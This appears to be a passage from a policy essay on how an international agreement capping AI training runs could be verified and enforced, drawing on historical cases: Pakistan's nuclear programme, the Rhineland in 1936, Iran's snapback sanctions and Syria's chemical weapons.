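The United States may have made the opposite error over Pakistan by declining to find a breach. It was supplying Pakistan with military aid, partly because Pakistan passed American help to the Afghan fighters resisting the Soviet Union, but it also wanted to keep Pakistan from building a nuclear bomb. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) describes a September 1984 letter in which President Reagan asked Pakistan's ruler, General Zia, not to enrich uranium above 5 per cent, which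 is enough for reactors but not for weapons. Officials had disagreed about how openly to threaten a cut in aid, and the letter made no explicit threat.

In August 1985, Congress added the Pressler Amendment, which allowed aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not "possess" a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk that it would acquire one. Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler* calls the first certification factual and the second a matter of judgement, and argues that the amendment in effect favoured continued aid.

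Even the factual question of whether Pakistan possessed a nuclear device depended on a definition. In a secret memorandum of 16 June 1986, *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program and US Security Assistance*, Kenneth Adelman, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, reported that Pakistan had produced enough highly enriched uranium for one or more devices. The US government's definition of possession included having all the parts needed to assemble a device quickly. Adelman could not see a basis for his agency to support a convincing certificate.

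Four months later Reagan (1986), in *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*, certified Pakistan anyway. His finding was one sentence long and cited no evidence. The certificates for the next three years, from Reagan (1987), Reagan (1988) and Bush (1989), repeat the sentence word for word.

President Bush refused to certify Pakistan in October 1990, and the United States withheld 28 F-16 fighters that Pakistan had ordered. Senator Larry Pressler noted in the Congressional Record (1995) that Pakistan still hadn't received them. In 1992 Pakistan's foreign secretary acknowledged that the country had been able to build a bomb in 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

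The certificates may have been literally true. If "possess" meant owning an assembled bomb, Pakistan could have the uranium, the design and the components and still pass. But the narrow meaning suited a government that needed Pakistan's help, and Adelman assumed that, because of Afghanistan, Washington wouldn't want to end the aid. In the model, Afghanistan gave Washington a strong reason of its own not to act. That reason weakened when the last Soviet troops left in February 1989, but Bush still certified Pakistan eight months later. The Pakistani programme had also advanced by 1990, so the timing alone doesn't prove that officials had been ignoring evidence.

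A second law, the Solarz Amendment, also of 1985, cut off aid to any country that illegally tried to obtain American materials for a nuclear bomb. In July 1987 US authorities arrested Arshad Pervez, who had tried to buy a special steel used in uranium centrifuges. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) describes the debate that followed. Each side wanted the standard of evidence that suited its policy. State Department lawyers wanted the president to be free to wait for the trial. Stephen Solarz, the congressman behind the law, replied that the president had to act once a violation seemed more likely than not.

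A jury convicted Pervez on 17 December 1987, the day Reagan signed that year's certificate. In January Reagan accepted that the Solarz Amendment applied, then waived its penalty. The White House explained that a break with Pakistan would harm American strategic interests (Reagan Library, 1988). The Pressler Amendment had no such waiver, so a president who wanted the aid to continue had to certify that Pakistan met its terms. An AI agreement could avoid that pressure by letting A find a breach and openly decline to punish it. B would escape the penalty, but other states would learn of the breach.

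### How common each error is

Koch and colleagues studied four cases of violation, and in three of them the violator generally had more at stake than those trying to enforce the rules. By 1927 Britain and France had tired of enforcing Germany's disarmament, and within a few years of the 1991 war several members of the Security Council wanted to resume profitable relations with Iraq. This suggests that guarantors often ignore violations. The study can't show how often they accuse the innocent, because it includes only cases in which nobody now disputes the violation.

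The fourth case counts against the whole objection. In 1983 the United States found the Soviet Union building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in breach of the treaty limiting missile defences. America's allies doubted that the violation was serious, but the United States demanded for more than six years that the radar come down. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States had judged correctly, even though it was also the accuser and a rival. It also had good evidence, since satellites could photograph a fixed radar the size of a large building.

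### When the guarantor is the suspect

All of this assumes that A is judging B. If the agreement caps everyone's training runs, A can break it too, and may have more opportunity than B. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance in the AI supercomputers Epoch had tracked, and China about 15 per cent. These figures covered only a minority of the world's capacity, but if the true shares are similar, the country most likely to guarantee a global cap also has most of the chips that could be used to break it.

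A would be an implausible judge of itself. In the model, its private cost of punishing itself would be well above M, so no amount of evidence would lead it to do so. B could not easily judge A either. It could monitor A's data centres by satellite, but if A also controlled the supply of chips, B's only real penalty would be to leave the agreement and lose those chips.

Cyprus faced this problem in 1974. Its delegate told the UN Security Council that the treaty had envisaged a threat from outside powers, but the danger had come from the guarantors. Article IV let one guarantor act against another's breach, but in practice that meant Turkish troops fighting on the island Turkey was supposed to protect.

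A might still keep to its own cap out of self-interest. If it feared an accident with a powerful model, or wanted B to keep complying, it could lose more than it gained by cheating. B would then be relying on A's view of its own interests, which can change after an election.

### Partial remedies

Publishing the standard of evidence before anyone signs would prevent some arguments like those over Pakistan. The parties could define a breach, set out what counts as proof, and require A to publish its reasons and its estimate of how likely the breach is. Other states could then see whether A had acted on a 10 per cent chance of a breach in one case and excused an 80 per cent chance in another, which they couldn't do from a one-sentence certificate. But A would still decide whether the standard had been met. Article IV had two published conditions, and Turkey and Greece disagreed about whether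 Turkey had met them.

An outside fact-finder makes it harder for A to misstate the evidence. Iraq had one, and its reports probably helped persuade other governments not to support the war, but didn't prevent it. No outside fact-finder had access to Pakistan's enrichment plant. Zia's government rejected independent verification as an intrusion on Pakistan's sovereignty when Solarz proposed it in 1986, according to the National Security Archive. The parties would therefore have to agree on access at the start. Even then, a fact-finder would restrain A only if A needed the support of states that believed the reports.

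Review after the event has the advantage of not delaying an urgent response. A could act first and then pay compensation if a panel decided that B was innocent. Call the payment *c*. The eager guarantor's threshold becomes

(W + c − b) ÷ (W + M + c)

With the earlier numbers, a payment of about 10.7 would raise the threshold from 5 per cent to the neutral 25 per cent. The same payment would push a reluctant guarantor further from neutral, raising its threshold from 65 to about 72 per cent. Negotiators would therefore need to know which way A leaned, or to penalise missed breaches as well. They would also need a way to collect the payment, such as holding A's money in advance, because a power strong enough to guarantee the agreement could refuse to pay. Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war reported in 2016, 13 years after the invasion, and had no power to compensate anybody.

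Adding a second guarantor with opposed interests does not by itself cancel out the bias, because the result depends on how the two decide. Suppose one would act above 5 per cent and the other above 65 per cent. The threshold is then 5 per cent if either may act alone and 65 per cent if both must agree, and neither is the neutral 25 per cent. In Cyprus, each guarantor could act alone once consultation failed, and the guarantors were old enemies with communities of their own on the island. A rival guarantor would be more useful as a critic, with full access to the evidence and a right to publish its disagreement, than as a second power with permission to attack.

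Equal inspection is the only one of these remedies that deals directly with A's compliance. A would register its chips, admit inspectors and face the same tests as B, even though no one could force it to accept a penalty. Nuclear safeguards provide a partial precedent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the United States to accept IAEA safeguards, but Washington offered to open its civilian nuclear sites, partly to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan that inspections wouldn't put their industries at a disadvantage. The offer excluded sites of direct importance to national security, and the IAEA has inspected only a few of the rest.

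An exclusion like that would be much more damaging in an AI agreement, because the most important training runs may take place in clusters that A considers vital to its security. A could also accept equal inspection in the treaty and then pass a domestic law that lets it refuse inspections. The US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the president to refuse a challenge inspection that may threaten national security. B would want to read A's implementing laws before opening its own data centres to inspectors.

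## Whether a separate verdict gets enforced

Taking the verdict away from the guarantor would deal with much of A's bias, but a judge with no army and no chip supply depends on others to act. If they don't, B can lose its case and keep its forbidden model. In simplified form, B complies if

chance that the adjudicator finds the breach × chance that others act on the finding × penalty > gain from cheating

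Suppose an excellent inspectorate secures a finding in 80 per cent of breaches, but other states act on only one finding in ten. B then faces an 8 per cent chance of punishment for a breach. Perfect inspections would raise this to only 10 per cent. If states acted on half of all findings, it would rise to 40 per cent, even without better inspections.

### The Rhineland, 1936

The Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed after losing the First World War, created an excluded zone in the Rhineland, next to France and Belgium. Germany could not station troops or build fortifications west of the Rhine or within 50 kilometres east of it. Allied soldiers occupied part of the zone until 1930, after which only treaties kept the German army out.

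Germany had accepted the zone again, this time voluntarily, in the Locarno Treaty of 1925. All five parties guaranteed the zone and the nearby borders, but Britain and Italy were the outside guarantors, with no territory of their own at stake. According to the text in the US State Department's *Treaty of mutual guaranty between Germany, Belgium, France, Great Britain and Italy*, an ordinary complaint would go through three steps:

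1. The party alleging a breach took it at once to the Council of the League of Nations.
2. If the Council was satisfied that the breach had occurred, it notified the parties of its finding.
3. Each party then came "immediately to the assistance" of the victim.

Locarno made an exception for "flagrant" breaches. Each party had to help without waiting for the Council once it had decided for itself that the breach was an unprovoked act of aggression and that troops gathering in the zone made immediate action necessary. The treaty therefore separated the judge from the guarantors only in ordinary cases.

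On 7 March 1936 Hitler sent about 20,000 soldiers into the zone and told the other parties that Germany no longer considered the treaty binding. He claimed that France had already undermined it by making a pact with the Soviet Union. The Council met in London, where Joachim von Ribbentrop defended Germany, and resolved on 19 March that Germany was in breach.

Britain and Italy now had a duty to assist France and Belgium, but neither used force or imposed sanctions on Germany. The British government had already considered giving up the zone in exchange for an agreement on air forces, and much of the public saw no reason to go to war over German soldiers on German soil. Britain's military chiefs had warned privately that the country lacked the forces to honour the treaty, according to Military Wiki, a volunteer-written encyclopedia. Italy was itself under League sanctions for invading Ethiopia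 and had little wish to help the countries imposing them.

France could have acted alone, but its generals wanted a large mobilisation first. They estimated German strength at close to 300,000 by counting police and paramilitaries. France also had a caretaker government, a weak currency and an election seven weeks away. Many historians think the Germans would have withdrawn if the French had advanced, although others think they would have fought.

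Nobody disputed the facts, because Germany had announced the breach itself. In the earlier threshold model, the chance of a breach was 100 per cent, and the guarantors still thought acting would be worse for them than letting it pass. Until the Council ruled, Britain could argue that the breach wasn't flagrant, since the troops showed no sign of attacking France. The ruling removed that excuse, and Britain turned to negotiations, which failed. In 1937 Britain and France released Belgium from its obligations to them under the treaty, and in May 1940 Germany invaded both Belgium and France.

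### Iran, from disclosure to air strikes

With Iran, even the finding of non-compliance took years. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. IAEA inspectors confirmed within months that Iran had hidden nuclear work, but the agency's board didn't find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005. Much of the delay was deliberate, because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and preferred to keep a finding in reserve.

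The board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions on 23 December, four years and four months after the disclosure. Russia and China could have vetoed them but voted in favour, and they supported three more rounds by 2010. Iran kept enriching uranium, and in 2015 it reached a deal that limited its programme in return for sanctions relief. American and European restrictions on its oil and banks had probably done more than the UN sanctions to make it agree. Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the following year.

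On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. The finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which Iran had failed to explain. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

The attacks were not enforcement of the board's verdict. Israel had prepared them well in advance, and the board had neither reported Iran to the Security Council nor asked anyone to use force. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said a few days later his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

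The attacks also left the inspectors knowing less. They had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The agency withdrew all its inspectors for their safety by the end of June 2025, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026), and Iran hasn't let them back into the bombed sites. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reported that in November 2026 the agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material.

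### How snapback works

UN sanctions came back by a route that didn't depend on the IAEA's finding. Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 deal, lifted the earlier sanctions but let them return as follows:

1. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of an issue that it believed to be "significant non-performance". The deal's members were Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and Iran.
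2. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to.
3. If the Council adopted no such resolution, the old sanctions applied again.

An ordinary sanctions resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, so Russia can block new sanctions on Iran by voting no. Under snapback, the same rule applied to a resolution to keep sanctions lifted, so France alone could have restored them by vetoing it, even if the other 14 members objected.

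Snapback also had no neutral judge. The accuser only had to believe that Iran had not met its commitments, and neither the IAEA nor a court had to agree. If an AI agreement copied the clause exactly, A could restore penalties on B just by accusing it, and B would again depend on A's fairness.

The United States tried to use the procedure in August 2020, but 13 of the 15 Council members objected that the country had already left the deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered it on 28 August 2025, about seven weeks before their right to do so expired. Two resolutions to preserve the relief won only four votes each. The sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*.

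Russia, China and Iran say the UN sanctions never returned. Russia argues that the United States lost the right to invoke snapback by leaving the deal, and that the three European countries lost it by breaking their own commitments. On this view, Resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October 2025, ending the Council's involvement. The Europeans reply that they acted in time and that the old sanctions, the committee overseeing them and its panel of experts have been restored. No court has settled the question. Security Council Report (2025), an independent organisation that follows the Council, set out both positions.

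### Sanctions without a committee

Snapback could restore the rules, but the Council still had to appoint people to oversee them. The sanctions committee needs a chair chosen by consensus among Council members, and by September 2026 the committee had not met since its return, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. In April Russia and China rejected eight candidates for the panel of experts. On 17 September they vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate, although 11 members had voted for it, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026).

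Each government therefore applies its own view of the law. The European Union restored its own sanctions on Iran in September 2025, and Britain insists that the UN sanctions bind every member. According to VOA, the United States has accused Russia of breaching the sanctions by buying missiles from Iran and, in January 2026, by supplying Iran with attack helicopters.

The IAEA's verdict has also made little difference so far. On 9 September 2026 its board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The referral came 15 months after the verdict because it needed a separate resolution, and another war had already begun in February. The Council discussed Iran on 27 October, but Russia and China could veto any new penalty. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council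 over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

Iran still wants something in return for access. Its president said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The finding may therefore have some value in negotiations, even though nobody can enforce it through the Council.

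### Syria, 2013–2026

In Syria, Russia went further and used its veto to close the inquiry that was naming the culprits. The case began in August 2013, when a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, possibly more than 1,400. After the United States threatened air strikes, Syria quickly joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. A believable threat therefore achieved a good deal before any international inquiry had assigned blame. But Syria had declared only 26 sites, and the OPCW believes there were another 100, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

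The Security Council had promised measures if Syria broke its commitments but hadn't specified them, so any penalty needed a new vote. In 2015 the Council set up a joint UN–OPCW inquiry to identify who was using chemical weapons. The inquiry blamed Syrian forces for several chlorine attacks, and in February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over them. In a report that October, the inquiry also blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack that had killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April. Russia vetoed the inquiry's renewal once shortly before the report and twice more in November, and the inquiry ended.

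Western governments then turned to the OPCW, where no member has a veto. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let its staff identify those responsible. The team formed to do this found that the Syrian air force had carried out attacks at Ltamenah in March 2017 and Saraqib in February 2018.

In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the organisation, the first time they had punished a member in this way. The penalty came four years after the Ltamenah attacks, and i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* describes it as "largely symbolic". In 2023 the members recommended that states stop supplying Syria with certain chemicals and equipment, but had no power to order it.

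The United States struck Syria before these verdicts were issued. In 2017 it fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun, six months before the joint inquiry reported. In April 2018 it struck again, with Britain and France, a week after a chlorine attack on Douma and just as OPCW inspectors were about to start work there. The OPCW blamed the Syrian air force for the Douma attack in 2023, so the three governments had named the right culprit. But the attacks at Saraqib and Douma show that the 2017 strike had not stopped Syria from using chemical weapons.

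Syria began cooperating properly only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government opened undeclared sites that held dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. The OPCW restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026.

### The three cases compared

The Iran and Syria agreements had no guarantors like those named at Locarno, so the table lists the permanent members of the Security Council as the states expected to enforce them.

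| | Rhineland | Iran | Syria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto for the accused or its ally | None that stopped the finding | Over new UN penalties, but not over the IAEA's finding or snapback | Over the joint inquiry and UN penalties, but not at the OPCW |
| Penalty fixed beforehand | Partly: a duty to assist, by unspecified means | Not in 2002–06, but yes under snapback | Only the loss of membership rights, which needed a vote |
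| Cost of acting | High: a possible war with Germany | Low for European sanctions, high for military action | Low for suspending votes, high for a clash with Russia |
| Action without waiting for the verdict | None | Israeli and American strikes before the Security Council had considered the finding | American strikes in 2017, and American, British and French strikes in 2018 |

Veto power only partly explains whether a verdict gets enforced. The finding against Germany went unenforced even though nobody blocked it, and Russia and China let the 2006 sanctions on Iran through when they could have vetoed them. GCSP lists a state's allies on the Security Council among the factors that complicate decisions about compliance, and those allies' interests can change. By 2025, Russia was using Iranian-designed drones in its war in Ukraine and had much more reason to protect Iran than in 2006.

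Fixing the penalty beforehand saved time. Snapback took 30 days, compared with 15 months from the IAEA's finding to its referral. But Locarno also fixed the guarantors' duty beforehand, and they ignored it. The difference is probably that sanctions on Iran returned unless the Council acted, and the European governments that restored them had little trade with Iran left to lose, while Locarno required governments to decide to confront an army.

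In these cases, the burden on the enforcing states seems to matter most. They usually imposed penalties they could bear easily, such as suspending Syria's voting rights, whether or not those penalties were likely to change anything. The air strikes are the main exception, but even then the attackers chose targets that could do them only limited harm in return. Three famous cases can't show how often states ignore a verdict, though, because a government that quietly corrects a breach attracts much less attention.

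### Penalties for an AI breach

Suppose an independent panel finds that B has used its 10,000 H100s for a forbidden training run. The other parties could cut off B's chips, impose wider sanctions or try to close the building.

Cutting off chips would be the easiest penalty to carry out, because the governments that control the supply would only have to refuse export licences. A treaty could make deliveries stop automatically after a finding of violation unless the members voted to continue them. That would keep snapback's default but require an independent verdict first. The supplying countries would still lose sales, and one of them could undo the penalty by continuing to sell. B could also keep using the chips it already had, unless they were designed to stop working when a licence lapsed.

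Wider sanctions need the cooperation of far more governments. China is the largest trading partner of well over 100 countries, and most of them would lose much more by punishing it than Europe lost by punishing Iran. Snapback would also be too slow. If A triggered its 30-day countdown when B began a 30-day training run, the sanctions would start on the day B finished. An AI agreement would need a countdown of a few days, or temporary restrictions while the panel considered the case.

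Closing the building would do the most to stop an unfinished run, but outsiders could do it only with B's consent or by force. B's government might agree to close a private company's data centre to protect its own standing in the agreement. It would be much less likely to close a military one, and the other parties would have to choose between using force and accepting the violation, as France did in 1936. An attack could also leave them worse informed, as happened in Iran.

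The Iranian case also shows that the parties should staff and fund a sanctions committee before anyone is accused. If the members appointed its chair, funded its experts and chose replacements when they signed, B's friends could not leave those posts empty after a finding against B.

Negotiators should also include small penalties. GCSP argues that no violation should be ignored, but that some deserve a stronger response than others. An inaccurate chip register might lead to extra inspections, refusing to admit inspectors might lead to a pause in deliveries, and a banned run might lead to a full cut-off. If the only penalty were a complete break with B, the other parties would probably overlook all but the worst breaches, and might overlook even those.

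### Where the comparison fails

An AI breach may be much harder to reverse than earlier breaches of other agreements. France and Britain could still have forced German troops out of the Rhineland in 1937, though it would have been harder than in 1936. Inspectors found Syrian bombs years after Assad's government had hidden them, and could still destroy them. But once B has finished a model and copied it, no penalty can ensure that every copy is deleted. Late enforcement may still deter the next breach, but it does less to undo the last one.

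A country accused of breaking an AI agreement may also be far more powerful than Iran or Syria. Those two needed a permanent member of the Security Council to protect them, but the United States and China are permanent members and could veto penalties against themselves. A treaty that sent serious breaches to the Council, as the nuclear and chemical agreements do, would therefore give the UN no effective way to penalize the two countries most likely to carry out a dangerous training run.

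Fear could make enforcement more likely than it was in 1936. Few people in Britain thought German soldiers in Cologne threatened their own lives, but A might believe that B's next model could leave it defenceless. That fear would also give A more reason to attack before the other members had agreed on a response, as Israel did in 2025.
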